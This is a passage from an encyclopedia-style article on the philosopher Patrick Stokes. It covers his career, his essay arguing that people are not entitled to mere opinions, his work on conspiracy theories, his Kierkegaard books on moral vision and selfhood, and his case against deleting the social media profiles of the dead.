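# Patrick Stokes: from Kierkegaard scholarship to the philosophy of online death

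## Education, academic posts and public writing

Patrick Stokes is an Australian philosopher and Associate Professor of Philosophy at Deakin University in Melbourne. He began as a scholar of Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855), the Danish philosopher and religious writer whose work marks the start of existentialism. Since 2012 he has also published on what happens to people's online lives after they die.

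Digital remains are the data someone leaves behind at death, such as profiles, messages, photographs and recordings. A chatbot of the dead, also called a griefbot or deathbot, is an AI system that uses such data to talk as a particular dead person did. Mourners already use these systems. Hulick (2026) reported in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than factual accuracy in making them feel real. Other families have generated video. O’Grady (2026) covered a Harvard panel in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*. The panel included Stacey Wales, whose family made an AI-generated courtroom statement depicting Wales's late brother.

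Stokes's work on Kierkegaard and his work on online death both concern personal identity, the question of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. A woman of sixty has forgotten most of what she did at six and wants quite different things, yet she looks at her school photograph and says "that was me". Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes her right. Kierkegaard wrote a great deal about what it is to be a self with a past and a future, and almost as much about death. Stokes wrote two books on Kierkegaard's account of the self, *Kierkegaard's Mirrors* (2010) and *The Naked Self* (2015). The question of identity also arises when someone wonders whether a dead father's Facebook page preserves a part of him, or whether a chatbot could be him. Stokes published the article "Ghosts in the Machine: Do the Dead Live On in Facebook?" in 2012 and the book *Digital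 Souls* in 2021. On Reimagine's website, he gives his purpose as rethinking "how we are to live with the dead" now that technology keeps them so vividly present.

### Training and posts

Stokes is from Melbourne and took a BA in philosophy and a PhD at the University of Melbourne, according to Deakin University's staff page *Patrick Stokes*. He traces his interest in philosophy to encountering existentialism as an undergraduate. He then held research fellowships in three countries, and Deakin's older *Staff profile* lists their dates.

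From July to December 2007, Stokes held a fellowship at the Hong Kierkegaard Library of St Olaf College in Northfield, Minnesota. *The Tenth International Kierkegaard Conference* (Hong Kierkegaard Library, 2026) describes the library as a research centre with about 20,000 volumes, many in editions that Kierkegaard owned. The Danish Research Council for the Humanities then funded Stokes's postdoctoral project at the University of Copenhagen's Kierkegaard research centre from 2008 to 2010. He had also won an Irish fellowship for the same project at University College Dublin, but turned it down because he had already accepted the Danish funding. He reads and writes Danish, so he can work from Kierkegaard's original texts.

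Stokes held the last of the three posts at the University of Hertfordshire in England from 2010 to 2012, on a Marie Curie fellowship from the European Commission. CORDIS, the Commission's database of funded research, has a project summary that does not name a researcher but matches Stokes's fellowship in host town, scheme, year and subject. Its starting point is that people always ask questions about personal identity in the present, about a past they regret or a future they fear. The project's aim was therefore to study how a self that exists in the present relates, in both emotion and thought, to past and future events, with remorse, pride, guilt and the concern for survival as test cases. Much of what Stokes later wrote about the dead draws on this distinction between the present self and the human being who lasts through time.

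Stokes joined Deakin as a lecturer in 2012, became a senior lecturer, and is now Associate Professor in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences. Deakin University's newest page, also titled *Patrick Stokes*, lists him as a member of the Deakin Institute for Citizenship and Globalisation as well. The institute was called the Alfred Deakin Institute until September 2025, when it changed its name as part of a university-wide rebranding (*Introducing our new identity*, 2025). At the time of the older profile, he was teaching courses on world religions and the philosophy of religion, and one called "Love, Sex, and Death".

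During his months at St Olaf, Stokes and another young Kierkegaard scholar, Adam Buben, ran a symposium there on "Kierkegaard and Death" on 7 and 8 December 2007, sponsored by the Hong Kierkegaard Library. It led to a 2011 book of the same name, which they edited together. The book's library catalogue entry refers to Kierkegaard's "almost obsessive attention" to death and lists remembrance of the dead among the book's topics. In his chapter, Stokes asked whether the living have duties to the dead, a question he would soon ask about Facebook accounts. He and Buben, who is now at Leiden University, edited another large Kierkegaard volume with Eleanor Helms in 2019. They also share an Australian Research Council grant for 2024–26, "Digital Death and Immortality", which Deakin University lists at $93,029.

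### "You are not entitled to your opinion"

Stokes (2012) reached a far larger audience with *No, you're not entitled to your opinion*, a short essay on teaching for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. In it, he describes a warning he gives his students every year. They have all heard that everyone is entitled to an opinion, but he tells them this stops being true in the philosophy classroom, where "you are only entitled to what you can argue for."

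Stokes begins by observing that the word "opinion" covers very different things. Some opinions are tastes, such as a preference for strawberry ice cream over chocolate, and can't be argued with. Others are views on matters that concern most people, such as politics or how to live prudently. Still others rest on technical expertise, such as the opinions of a lawyer or a scientist. Stokes argues that problems arise when people treat a view about politics or immunology as a taste, so that anyone who keeps arguing with them seems rude.

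He then separates two meanings of "entitled". If it means that nobody may stop people from thinking and saying what they like, then everyone is entitled to an opinion, but this is "fairly trivial". If it means that others must treat the opinion as a serious candidate for the truth, the claim is false. People who use the phrase in an argument tend to shift from the first meaning to the second.

Stokes took his example from that week's news. WIN-TV, a regional television station in Wollongong, had run a story about a measles outbreak that included comment from Meryl Dorey, who had no medical qualifications and led the Australian Vaccination Network, a group opposed to vaccination. The public broadcaster's programme Media Watch criticised the station. WIN-TV had told a viewer who complained that the story was balanced because it presented both the doctors and the "choice groups". Stokes answers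 that this kind of balance makes sense in policy disputes, where people without scientific training have a stake and a say. Whether vaccines cause autism is a scientific question, and only one side had the expertise to comment on it. Dorey had defended her right to comment by pointing out that the politician Bob Brown talked about nuclear power without being a scientist. Stokes replies that Brown was commenting on what to do about the science, not on the physics itself. When Dorey accused the broadcaster of calling for censorship, she confused the two meanings of "entitled", since nobody had proposed to stop her from speaking.

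When the trade news site Mumbrella reprinted Stokes's essay, it reported that the piece had received more than a quarter of a million views on The Conversation, the most for any article since that site's launch. An open-access philosophy textbook now includes the essay. Four years after it appeared, in the Canadian radio interview *Actually, you're not entitled to your opinion* (CBC Radio, 2016), Stokes clarified that he has nothing against having opinions and thinks citizens must have them on some subjects. He objects to treating an opinion as the end of the matter, with no need to justify or revise it.

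The essay's classroom rule, that people are entitled to what they can argue for, still has a difficulty. A determined anti-vaccination campaigner can argue for hours, while most people who accept the medical consensus on measles could not defend it in any depth. So the ability to argue cannot be what separates them, and Stokes relies on expertise in the vaccination example. Rainey (2019), in *Entitlement*, a response on Oxford's practical ethics blog, agrees with Stokes and argues that people earn the entitlement by giving reasons and being consistent about what those reasons commit them to. Someone who gets up thirsty in the night, switches on the kitchen light and so frightens off a burglar may say that thirst prevented the burglary, but cannot later claim to have acted heroically. This standard still requires people to produce reasons of their own. Rainey comes closer to addressing the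 difficulty in a reply to a reader, where he writes that argument should give way to learning when someone else knows the field better.

Other readers thought Stokes had given too little weight to the phrase's free-speech meaning. One commenter on the Mumbrella reprint found it odd to call the right to say what you think trivial, since people have died for it. A commenter on Rainey's post preferred a world in which people believe any rubbish they like and everyone else is free to ignore it. Stokes could accept most of this, since he never disputes the right to speak. Rainey replied to the second commenter that bad opinions can spread, and that it would matter a good deal if, say, a climate change denier were put in charge of a national environmental policy unit.

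Stokes looked back on the essay in a later interview with Anna Vidot on ABC Radio Canberra, which the Alfred Deakin Institute summarised. "It almost feels a bit quaint now," he said. He had expected the denial of expertise to be a short-lived problem, but "if anything things got drastically worse". He also said more about expertise than he had in 2012, explaining that thinking for oneself includes knowing when one does not know enough, and that most knowledge comes from groups of people working in conversation, seldom from a lone individual who defies received opinion. This addresses much of what was wrong with the classroom rule. He added that getting one's opinions right is a moral matter because ungrounded opinions hurt people, for instance when they lead to an accusation against someone innocent.

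### Conspiracy theories and the ethics of accusation

Stokes's academic papers on conspiracy theories also centre on accusation. Philosophers in this field divide into generalists, who think that being a conspiracy theory is already a reason to doubt a theory, and particularists, who want to judge each theory on its own evidence. Particularists can point out that real conspiracies happen. Stokes accepts that strict generalism fails, but in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism* (2018) he argues that conspiracy theorising is also a social practice with a history and familiar explanations. The record of that practice gives reasons to reject some claims of the same type, though evidence can override those reasons. Alleging a conspiracy also means accusing somebody. His example is James Tracy, a professor in Florida who held that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax and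 demanded that a bereaved father prove his son had existed. Stokes calls his position "reluctant particularism", which means looking at the evidence but being slow to entertain the accusation.

His critics doubt that this middle position is stable. Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, sees it as another form of generalism, which means telling people what to think before they have looked at the evidence. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), who oppose particularism, complain that Stokes wants to have it both ways. They note that if "conspiracy theory" just means any hypothesis about a secret plot, generalism is obviously false and particularism trivially true. Stokes can reply that the practice he describes is much narrower than that. But this narrower focus is open to an objection in Dentith's *In Defence of Particularism* (2016), that one can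 theorise about a plot without accusing anyone, and that Stokes is really worried about the recycling of old stories that blame the usual scapegoats. Dentith grants that particularists have been naive to assume that evidence will prevail.

Dentith and Stokes continued the argument by email and published the exchange in *Corresponding Conspiracy Theory Theorists, Part III* (Dentith and Stokes 2024). Stokes holds that people must begin by trusting one another, and that trust always goes a little beyond the evidence. Nobody can answer a betrayed spouse by citing statistics on infidelity. Dentith accepts this for friends and neighbours but not for institutions, which Dentith thinks have often shown that they do not deserve trust. Dentith's position seems the stronger one. Stokes concedes that naive trust in institutions is a problem, and that his own model, in which one stays open to a known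 traitor while guarding against the treachery, fits relations between individuals better. This also matters for the opinion essay, because a layperson who defers to immunologists is mostly trusting institutions.

### Prize, radio and magazines

The Australasian Association of Philosophy gave Stokes its 2014 Media Prize, for the best piece by a professional philosopher in the popular media. According to Deakin University's *Life examined* (2014), the judges singled out three articles. One, in The Conversation, argued that it was wrong to celebrate Margaret Thatcher's death. The other two appeared in the magazine New Philosopher, one on personal identity and one titled "Do you really exist online?" The judges called them "models of accessible philosophical writing". Stokes hoped to spend the prize money on a dialogue between philosophers and scientists, so that philosophers could learn from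 people better at explaining their work. In the same interview he was already discussing "digital remains" and asking whether there might be a moral duty not to delete people after they have died.

He has since written, produced and presented programmes for ABC Radio National, the public broadcaster's talk network. He made "Last Light: The Valentich Mystery" (2019) and "The Lost Boys of Daylesford" (2021) for its history series, and "Gloomy Sunday" (2020), "The Bonhoeffer Moment" (2020) and the two-part "What's New in Death?" (2022) for The Philosopher's Zone. His journalism has appeared in outlets including Meanjin, The Age and Guardian Australia. More recently, he wrote for ArtsHub about *Revivification*, a Melbourne installation that uses clumps of neural tissue from the dead composer Alvin Lucier, and asked where the artist begins and ends.

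## Kierkegaard on moral vision and the self

A person can know all the facts about a distant disaster, or about their own past, and still not grasp that those facts concern them. This possibility is central to both of Stokes's books on Kierkegaard. *Kierkegaard's Mirrors* relates it to moral action, and *The Naked Self* relates it to personal identity.

### Two people watching the news

*Kierkegaard's Mirrors* (Stokes, 2010) begins with two people watching the same news bulletin in their separate suburban homes. They have nearly identical backgrounds, temperaments and moral commitments. The lead story is a catastrophe abroad, such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, and both viewers feel horror, pity and a strong sense that something should be done. Neither stops to consider whether to help. One jumps up to find the Red Cross's phone number, while the other, whom Stokes casts as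 himself, stays in the chair and goes on thinking about how terrible it is.

Stokes finds that the standard accounts of weakness of will, the obvious diagnosis, don't fit the man in the chair. Weakness of will, or akrasia, is knowing what one ought to do and failing to do it. Aristotle compares the weak-willed to people who are asleep, mad or drunk, or says they give in to a desire that opposes reason. But the man is sober and hasn't thought about the expense or the bother. Aristotle also suggests that such people hold a general principle without applying it to the case at hand. Here the principle would be "someone should do something" and the missing thought something like "I'm someone", but it is hard to believe that the caller reasoned that way. Followers of David Hume explain action by a belief joined to a desire, but the two viewers share the beliefs and both want the suffering to stop.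 The caller doesn't seem to experience a further desire to be the one who helps.

Since only one of the two viewers acted, perhaps that viewer has a generous disposition that the other lacks. Stokes answers that this reduces a disposition to a pattern of behaviour, and so gives up on explaining what people do by what goes on inside them. That answer is too quick, because a disposition could be a real psychological state that its owner never notices, such as a trained habit of attention. Two people with the same conscious thoughts could differ in it. Stokes himself ends up looking for roughly this kind of difference, one that appears in neither the viewers' thoughts nor their emotions.

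His proposal is that the man in the chair sees the suffering as morally compelling, while the caller sees it as compelling *her*. This is what he means by moral vision: the perception already contains a demand on the perceiver, who needs no separate decision to help. The caller still has to work out whether to send money, organise a food drive or get on a plane, but not whether to do anything. Stokes thinks that pausing over that would often count against someone. Most people think better of a passer-by who sees a stranger drop $20 and hands it straight back than of one who first weighs up whether to. (He makes an exception for a stranger in a ski mask who is running out of a bank.)

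Some philosophers deny that such unreflective acts are moral at all. Christine Korsgaard compares them to an animal defending her cub, which is lovely to see but isn't morality. Norman Lillegard makes a similar point about Oskar Schindler, who saved his Jewish workers out of passion and, in Lillegard's view, was not motivated by a rational conception of himself. Stokes replies that an immediate response can express someone's character better than a deliberated one, and that Schindler may have seen his workers rightly even if he failed to see his wife that way. A harder case is someone who rings the Red Cross out of mere habit. Stokes responds with John Davenport's reading of what Kierkegaard calls earnestness, a settled disposition that stays fresh each time a person acts on it. This answer is thin, since an onlooker, and perhaps even the caller, could not always tell earnestness from routine.

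Kierkegaard calls what the caller has *interesse*, or interest, from the Latin for "to be between". Stokes takes the term's technical sense from *Johannes Climacus*, an unfinished manuscript in which consciousness relates reality to the ideas through which a person grasps it. On Stokes's reading, that relation always refers back to the conscious person. Interest is this sense of being involved, and it accompanies seeing without becoming one of the things seen. A driver going to the shops knows how to drive throughout the trip without thinking about that knowledge. Similarly, the caller has a sense of being involved while attending only to the victims.

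This allows Stokes to answer the worry that such a morality is self-absorbed. It also helps with the old complaint that Kierkegaard's *Works of Love* turns the other person into a mere occasion for doing one's duty. Because the caller isn't thinking about herself, the sufferer can be both a particular individual and a demand on her. But the account is partly a reconstruction. Kierkegaard had largely stopped using the word in this sense by the late 1840s, so Stokes has to argue that the same structure continues without the name in later works such as *The Sickness Unto Death*.

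### Seeing oneself in the mirror

Stokes (2007) had already developed the model for this kind of seeing in an article in the journal *Inquiry*, also called *Kierkegaard's Mirrors*. People in front of a mirror normally just see themselves, without inspecting the image, checking it for accuracy and concluding that it shows them. Stokes points out in the book's chapter on mirrors that they rarely even notice that the image is reversed, though photographs of them are not. Moral vision should work the same way, so someone who has to infer "this applies to me" from a correct description of the situation has already missed something.

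Kierkegaard is especially good at describing people who fail to recognise themselves. In one of his jokes, a barefoot peasant comes to town, buys shoes and stockings, gets drunk and falls asleep in the road. A coachman shouts at him to move or have his legs run over. The peasant looks down, doesn't recognise the shoes, and tells the man to drive on, because those aren't his legs. A grimmer example comes from the Bible. King David has taken another man's wife and sent the husband to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb, and David is furious and condemns the thief. Nathan has to tell David that he is the man. David's moral judgment is sound, so further argument about theft would not have helped him see this.

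The man in the chair is in David's position. Stokes continues the example by having the two viewers meet in the street the next day, where the man in the chair thinks what a wonderful person the caller is. Admiring someone's singing is harmless if one can't sing, but he could have made the phone call himself, and admiring it is a way of avoiding it. Stokes applies the same point to his own profession, and asks whether someone who has studied moral philosophy for years without seeing his own moral standing in it understands morality at all.

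A viewer might, however, see clearly that the television appeal is meant for him and still not ring, which would be ordinary weakness of will (akrasia). Stokes says that a perfect agent would see, judge and act in a single moment, that there may never be such an agent, and that people go wrong in the gaps between these steps. If he treats every failure to act as a failure to see, no case could count against his view. Otherwise, some of those failures are still akrasia. The television case supports the more modest claim that one common kind of inaction is a failure of recognition.

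Helms (2010), in a review for *International Philosophical Quarterly*, judged the book original, rigorous and on the whole successful. Helms's main complaint is about "non-thetic", the term Stokes takes from Jean-Paul Sartre for awareness that comes before reflection. Helms would prefer "pre-reflective", because for Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the "thetic" side of an experience is the way its object appears, whether as real, remembered or imagined. This objection leads to a rival explanation of the opening case, since the two viewers might differ in how real the disaster is to them. Stokes stipulates that their thoughts and feelings match, but it isn't clear that this covers how real the pictures seem. Because Stokes relies on parables, Helms also asks whether a merely possible situation could make anyone feel implicated. The David story suggests an answer, since Nathan's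 invented tale of the rich man and the lamb brought David back to a crime he had really committed.

### Chains, stories and the one who asks

People can also fail to recognise themselves in their own past, which connects moral vision to personal identity. Most current theories of personal identity descend from John Locke, who tied identity to consciousness instead of to a body or a soul. Modern psychological-continuity theorists hold that someone today is the same person as someone thirty years ago if a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them. Sleep or temporary amnesia need not break the chain.

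Defenders of narrative identity think a life is more than a chain, because its parts make sense only within a whole that has a direction. Stokes (2010), in *Naked Subjectivity*, explains the difference with two Old English texts. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle* could start and stop in different years and still be a good chronicle, but *Beowulf* would be a fragment if it broke off on the way to the monster's lake. Some narrativists, such as Alasdair MacIntyre, add that people ought to give their lives this unity. The critic Galen Strawson accuses narrativists of confusing that moral claim with the psychological one, and John Lippitt points out that a morally shabby life can be entirely coherent.

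Davenport and Anthony Rudd have claimed Kierkegaard as a narrativist, and Lippitt has resisted. Stokes takes no side on that, or on whether narrativism is true. He argues instead that there is something it leaves out:

1. A life story needs a teller. If people are the product of the stories they tell, as Daniel Hutto asks, who was there to do the telling?
2. "I" does not refer to the story. Someone who says "I am moving to America tomorrow" doesn't mean that a whole life story is moving. Only a stretch of the story will take place there.
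3. So there must already be a self in some thinner sense. Rudd concedes this, because Kierkegaard tells people to become selves, and somebody has to be there to take on the task.
4. People experience this thinner self, and it exists in the present. The philosopher Dan Zahavi describes it as the sense, in every experience, that the experience is mine. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks it arises anew with each pulse of consciousness. Severe amnesia can damage the autobiographical self and leave this one intact, but never the reverse.
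5. This is the self that asks the questions that make identity matter, such as "will it be me who is tortured tomorrow, after the brain swap?" That question is not the same as asking whether some object persists between two dates.
6. Psychological-continuity theorists ask about persistence between two dates, and anyone could ask that about anyone. Narrativists come closer, because they ask which past or future someone can regard as his or her own. But they also answer by describing something that lasts, so both leave out the one who is asking now.

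In a separate paper, *Is Narrative Identity Four-Dimensionalist?*, Stokes supports the second step. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, narrativists who take the self to be real must think of it as having parts in time, as a road has parts in space. Only one stage of a person would then exist at any moment. Marya Schechtman has pointed out that this stage would itself be a talking, rational agent who says "I", so there would be two persons where there should be one.

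Rudd replies to the fourth step that a bare "I" is a drastically diminished self, of the sort that brain damage might leave, rather than a self to which something still has to be added. Stokes answers that the bare "I" and the agent with a rich history can still be distinguished, and that every such agent is also a bare "I". Stokes has the better of this exchange, but his final step is weaker. People always ask "where am I?" from a particular point in space, but that doesn't show that they have no size. Similarly, asking about the future in the present doesn't prove that the person asking exists only in the present. Stokes partly allows for this, since he says only that selves have no duration if we are to be true to the experience of being one. A psychological-continuity theorist could accept that claim and keep their theory.

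Suppose a retired teacher remembers humiliating a boy in front of the class forty years ago. He can still picture the boy's face and recall the joke he made, yet it feels like something he once watched a colleague do. Stokes's *The Naked Self* (2015) deals with this sort of alienation from one's past and future. A psychological-continuity theorist can tell the teacher that memory and character connect him to the young man at the blackboard, and he will agree. A narrativist can help him fit the episode into his life by pointing out that he was new and frightened of the class, and that he later grew kinder. He may accept this too, but a biographer could have written the same account, and it doesn't make him wince. He doesn't yet recognise himself in the man who told the joke, so he doesn't feel that it is his to be ashamed of and perhaps to apologise for.

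The example also shows why Stokes needs a second notion. The boy, now past fifty, rightly holds the teacher responsible, but if only the present mattered, the teacher's detachment would mean he owed the boy nothing. In Stokes's later vocabulary, the self is the subject as experienced from the inside, in the present, and the person is the human being extended over time whom others recognise, remember and hold responsible. (*Naked Subjectivity* mostly uses "human being" instead of "person".) Stokes agrees with Rudd that someone becomes a self in the full sense by identifying with that human being, and that this identification has to be felt.

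### The naked self

The title of *The Naked Self* comes from an image shared by two of Kierkegaard's pseudonyms, invented authors with their own outlooks whose words he asked readers not to attribute to him. In *Either/Or*, Judge William describes a moment of choice in which the personality emerges "as naked as the infant from the mother's womb". It has shed its history and social roles, but must at once take them all back and accept responsibility for them. A narrativist can accept this image because the naked self becomes part of a life story almost immediately.

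On Stokes's reading, Anti-Climacus, the devout Christian to whom Kierkegaard attributed *The Sickness Unto Death*, holds that the naked self is always present, because at any moment eternity might ask whether this human being has lived in despair. Stokes bases this reading on a puzzle in the text. Anti-Climacus writes that people can lose their selves, but also that to despair is to fail to be a self, and that anyone who turns out to be in despair has been in despair for life. It seems to follow that nobody who despairs ever had a self to lose. Stokes resolves the contradiction by always asking the question in the present tense: if judgment came now, would this human being be a self?

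The prospect of judgment after death is also a problem for the modern theories. If the next life strips away social ties and psychological traits, nothing that either camp calls a self could reach it. Stokes asks, "Can narratively-unified life-stories go to hell?" Narrativists could reply that the idea of a final judgment only gives life a direction, and Davenport says something similar, that a character becomes fixed for ever at death. Stokes objects that even this requires a point of view from outside the story.

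Frierson (2016), reviewing *The Naked Self* in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, called it "a great book" and a model of how to bring the history of philosophy to bear on current metaphysics. According to Frierson, Stokes begins by offering Kierkegaard's descriptions of experience as a resource for philosophers in Locke's tradition, and ends by arguing that Kierkegaard's project is different from theirs and more interesting. In the conclusion, Stokes also raises objections to his own position through an imagined questioner.

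If Kierkegaard's project is different because it is religious, a reader without his faith may wonder how much of it still holds. In the earlier book, Stokes thought that a non-believer could still find Kierkegaard's account of the self compelling, as long as nobody used the ideas elsewhere before understanding what they rested on. The six steps above support him, since none of them mentions God. But they don't explain why the present self has to answer for a whole life, including the parts it feels no connection with. Anti-Climacus's explanation is that each person will have to answer for it in eternity. If the retired teacher doesn't believe that, he will need another reason, probably what he owes the boy.

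## What the living owe to the digital dead

The boy the teacher humiliated is alive, so he can accept or refuse an apology. If he had died at thirty, he could do neither. Many people would still say the teacher owes him something, perhaps to stop telling the joke for laughs, but it is hard to see how anyone can owe anything to a man who no longer exists. Stokes first looked for an answer in Kierkegaard.

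### Love without repayment

In the chapter of *Works of Love* (1847) on recollecting someone who is dead, Kierkegaard advises readers who want to know how unselfishly they love to look at how they treat the dead. The dead can't return a kindness or complain when they don't get one, and because they no longer change, a survivor whose love fades can't blame them for it. Kierkegaard therefore calls love for the dead the most unselfish, the freest and the most faithful. Marino (2024), in *On the Distinction between Recollection and Remembrance*, reads the chapter as saying that recollection requires inward effort from the survivor as well as memories.

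A duty to remember the dead could still be only a duty *regarding* them, concerned with the moral health of the living, much as a duty not to burn down a forest might be owed to the people who walk in it. In *Duties to the Dead?*, Stokes (2011) asks whether there are also duties *to* the dead, and finds grounds in *Works of Love* for saying that there are. Kierkegaard's description gives some support to this view, since the love he describes is unselfish, and a survivor who remembered the dead for self-improvement would be getting something back. But directing love at someone doesn't prove that there is anyone to receive it, just as a child's sincere letter to Father Christmas doesn't prove that he exists.

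Stokes accepts that the position is odd. In a note to a later paper, *Deletion as second death* (Stokes 2015), he describes the dead as "absolutely gone, and yet nonetheless still with us". He is replying to Geoffrey Scarre, who holds that the dead are simply dead, however vividly anyone imagines them. Stokes agrees that memory brings nobody back to life, but thinks an honest description of how survivors experience a death has to include both the absence of the dead and their continued presence.

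### The case against deletion

Stokes encountered a concrete version of the puzzle on Facebook when its list of suggested friends included at least two people who had died, as he recalled in Deakin University's *Facebook becomes the new medium so the dead can live on*. The site had marked their pages "in memory of" but still suggested that he get in touch. This led to the 2012 paper "Ghosts in the Machine", which applied the distinction between self and person to the dead. In remarks quoted in The Dish's *The Ghosts Of Facebook* (2012), Stokes follows the philosopher Mark Johnston in saying that people fear death as the end of the experience they are having right now. A web page doesn't prevent that, but it does preserve the photographs, the likes and dislikes and the conversations with friends, and friends go on using them.

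Stokes concludes in the 2012 paper that there is a deep contradiction in how people deal with death, because the dead live on as objects of duty and yet completely cease to exist. His own distinction makes this less of a contradiction than it sounds, since it is the self that has ended and the person who in some measure goes on. Over the next nine years he built an argument on it:

1. Someone exists as a person partly through the recognition of other people.
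2. Social media profiles are built to present one particular person, and are now one of the main ways in which people are present to each other.
3. A profile that outlives its user can therefore keep the dead user present as a person, though not as a self.
4. The living have a reason to keep the dead from disappearing altogether.
5. Deleting the profile removes part of what is left of the person, so it can wrong the dead.

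### Are the dead still persons?

Most philosophers would object that nobody is left to be recognised. They accept the Termination Thesis, that people cease to exist when they die. In "Are there dead persons?" (2019), Stokes attacks this thesis using Marya Schechtman's theory of personal identity, the Person Life View. According to his abstract on PhilPeople, Schechtman takes a person to be the single thing at which people direct all their practical and ethical judgments about someone. Others name, look after, make plans with, thank and blame the same individual. Infants and patients in a permanent vegetative state can't reflect on themselves, but their families treat them as members of the human world, and Schechtman counts them as persons.

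Stokes argues that the dead then qualify too, because people put the names of the dead on gravestones, keep promises to them and defend their reputations. If a place in such practices is enough for a patient who will never wake, it is hard to say why it stops being enough when the patient dies. Schechtman did not set out to prove this, and a critic might reject the theory because of it. Stokes thinks it counts in the theory's favour, because it fits how people behave towards the dead.

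Schechtman could block the conclusion by requiring that a person be alive, which would not exclude infants or unconscious patients. But she would have to justify that requirement, because her theory was supposed to identify persons by looking at human practices, not biology. Stokes's argument is a real challenge for people who already accept Schechtman's view. It gives psychological-continuity theorists much less reason to worry, because on their theory the patient in a vegetative state was already a doubtful case of personhood.

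### More than a memento

Even if there can be dead persons, it is a further question whether a Facebook page has anything to do with them. *Digital Souls* (Stokes 2021), Stokes's book on these ideas for general readers, begins with an email that a man called Tim received from the account of his lifelong friend Jack Fröse, who had been dead for months. The email said that Jack was watching Tim and told him to clean his attic. According to *The Online Hereafter*, Sipowicz's review of the book, Jack's mother didn't mind whether there was a dull explanation; the messages helped everyone remember him.

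A sceptic will say that the email was a memento and that a profile is a bigger one. A grandmother's brooch can also be priceless to one grandchild and worthless to a dealer, and nobody thinks it is part of her. Stokes answers that a brooch comes to stand for her by accident, whereas a profile "is built to present you specifically and individually". He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi between data that are only attached to a person and could have been different, such as a tax file number, and data that partly make up who the person is. In *Digital Remains*, Stokes puts profiles in the second class. He cites the family of Ben Ranaudo, an Australian soldier killed in Afghanistan. Ranaudo's Facebook page became a meeting place for people who knew him, and his sister Amy said that "you can hear him laughing".

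Stokes also draws on the theory of the extended mind, according to which a phone that stores numbers for its owner is part of the owner's mind. On this view people extend beyond their bodies and are, as he puts it, "smeared" across the things they use. This is the weakest support for his case. The phone counts as part of someone's mind because that person is using it, and death ends the use. Stokes comes close to conceding this in a note to *Deletion as second death*, where he suggests that a profile abandoned years before its owner died is less like a corpse than like a lock of hair.

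Stokes's argument is stronger when it relies on other people's experience of the profile, but then he has to deal with the suspicion that nothing online is quite real. The first chapter of *Digital Souls* addresses this suspicion through the case of Gregg Jevin, a man the comedian Michael Legge invented in February 2012 to announce his death. Twitter users, companies and even the BBC joined in the mourning, and Stokes posted a grumpy tweet about false grief. People could parody the conventions of online mourning because they knew them so well, but Stokes suspects they would have found it crass to mock a more familiar kind of grief. Some trolls who post abuse on memorial pages similarly excuse it by saying that the mourners there aren't really grieving.

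Stokes's essay "Kierkegaard's Critique of the Internet" (2020) deals with a philosophical form of the same doubt. Hubert Dreyfus had used Kierkegaard's attacks on the Danish press to argue that people who meet online are not properly present to each other, partly because they can't be physically hurt. Stokes agrees that social media make it easy to forget that one is talking to individuals, but he wonders whether Dreyfus had never heard of anyone "having her heart broken by a phone call". Applying the idea of interest from his earlier books, he argues that two people are present to each other in Kierkegaard's sense when they see each other as making a moral demand, wherever their bodies are.

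Sipowicz also asks why a profile should count for more than private letters, or even GPS records that would let a grandchild retrace someone's walks. People curate their profiles, too, and show such different sides to different groups that their closest relatives might not recognise some of those sides. Stokes can accept nearly all of this. If love letters also keep someone present, that is a reason not to burn them. He would have to give up only the claim that profiles are unique, which his argument against deletion doesn't need.

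### Wronging someone who is gone

Deletion might destroy part of a dead person without wronging anybody. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once it has come. Christopher Belshaw, whom Stokes cites, thinks that dying harms the person who dies, but that nothing afterwards can. He also points out that someone who believes in posthumous harms could still think them of "vanishingly low importance".

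The usual reply is that people can be wronged without feeling it. Simon Ings uses it in a review of a later book by Carl Öhman, who also thinks that a person extends beyond the self. Someone who speaks ill of a friend behind her back wrongs her even if she never finds out, and Öhman thinks the same holds after her death. The example proves that a wrong needn't be felt, but since the friend is still alive, it doesn't prove that the victim needn't exist.

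Joel Feinberg gave a different account of how the dead can be harmed. Living people have interests in what happens after they die, and on Feinberg's view a later event can defeat such an interest, which harms the person as they were when alive. This gives someone who doubts that the dead still exist as persons a reason not to delete a dead user's page, but only if that user cared whether it lasted, and many people have never thought about it. Stokes's account also covers these people, but it relies on a more controversial claim about what a person is.

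Stokes draws on Jeffrey Blustein's argument that remembering the dead rescues them from insignificance. The Ethics Centre's *Online grief and the digital dead* connects this with a remark it attributes to Goethe, that people die once when the heart stops and again when the last person who loves them dies. A profile can delay the second death. Stokes concludes that there is a more than trivial obligation not to delete it. The reason behind this obligation is what philosophers call "pro tanto", meaning that it always counts for something but can be outweighed by other obligations. It may be outweighed by the dead person's own wish, since Stokes accepts that some people simply want to be forgotten, or by the privacy of others who appear on the page.

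He also compares digital remains to a corpse. Nobody inherits a body as property, but families have a limited and closely regulated right to decide what happens to it. The comparison is a good argument against treating a profile as ordinary property, but a weaker one for preserving it. People bury or cremate corpses, so the case for preservation has to rest on Blustein's argument instead.

A duty not to delete the profiles of the dead soon becomes a duty to maintain them, because a profile, unlike an untended headstone, lasts only as long as somebody pays to run the server. Facebook already had an estimated 30 million dead users in 2012, and Stokes admits to Deakin University that "we may be signing ourselves up for infinite costs". For now the companies have a motive to keep the pages, because mourners still look at advertisements, but Sipowicz asks what happens when the living are a minority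 on these sites. In another review of the book, *Can We Outlive Death on the Internet?*, Dasgupta stresses that a platform short of server space can erase the dead when it likes, and reads Stokes as calling on people to take control from the companies. A duty that falls on a firm that never knew the dead person looks more like a regulation than the unselfish love Kierkegaard described.

Even mourners can damage a dead person's profile, because each new tribute pushes her own posts further down the page. Stokes compares them to pilgrims who wear away a statue "through their gentle, loving contact". In 2015 he was less worried about this, suggesting that someone's social identity may keep changing after death as the people who knew her change. But if the point of the profile is to present her as she was, his later worry is justified.

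### When a family disagrees

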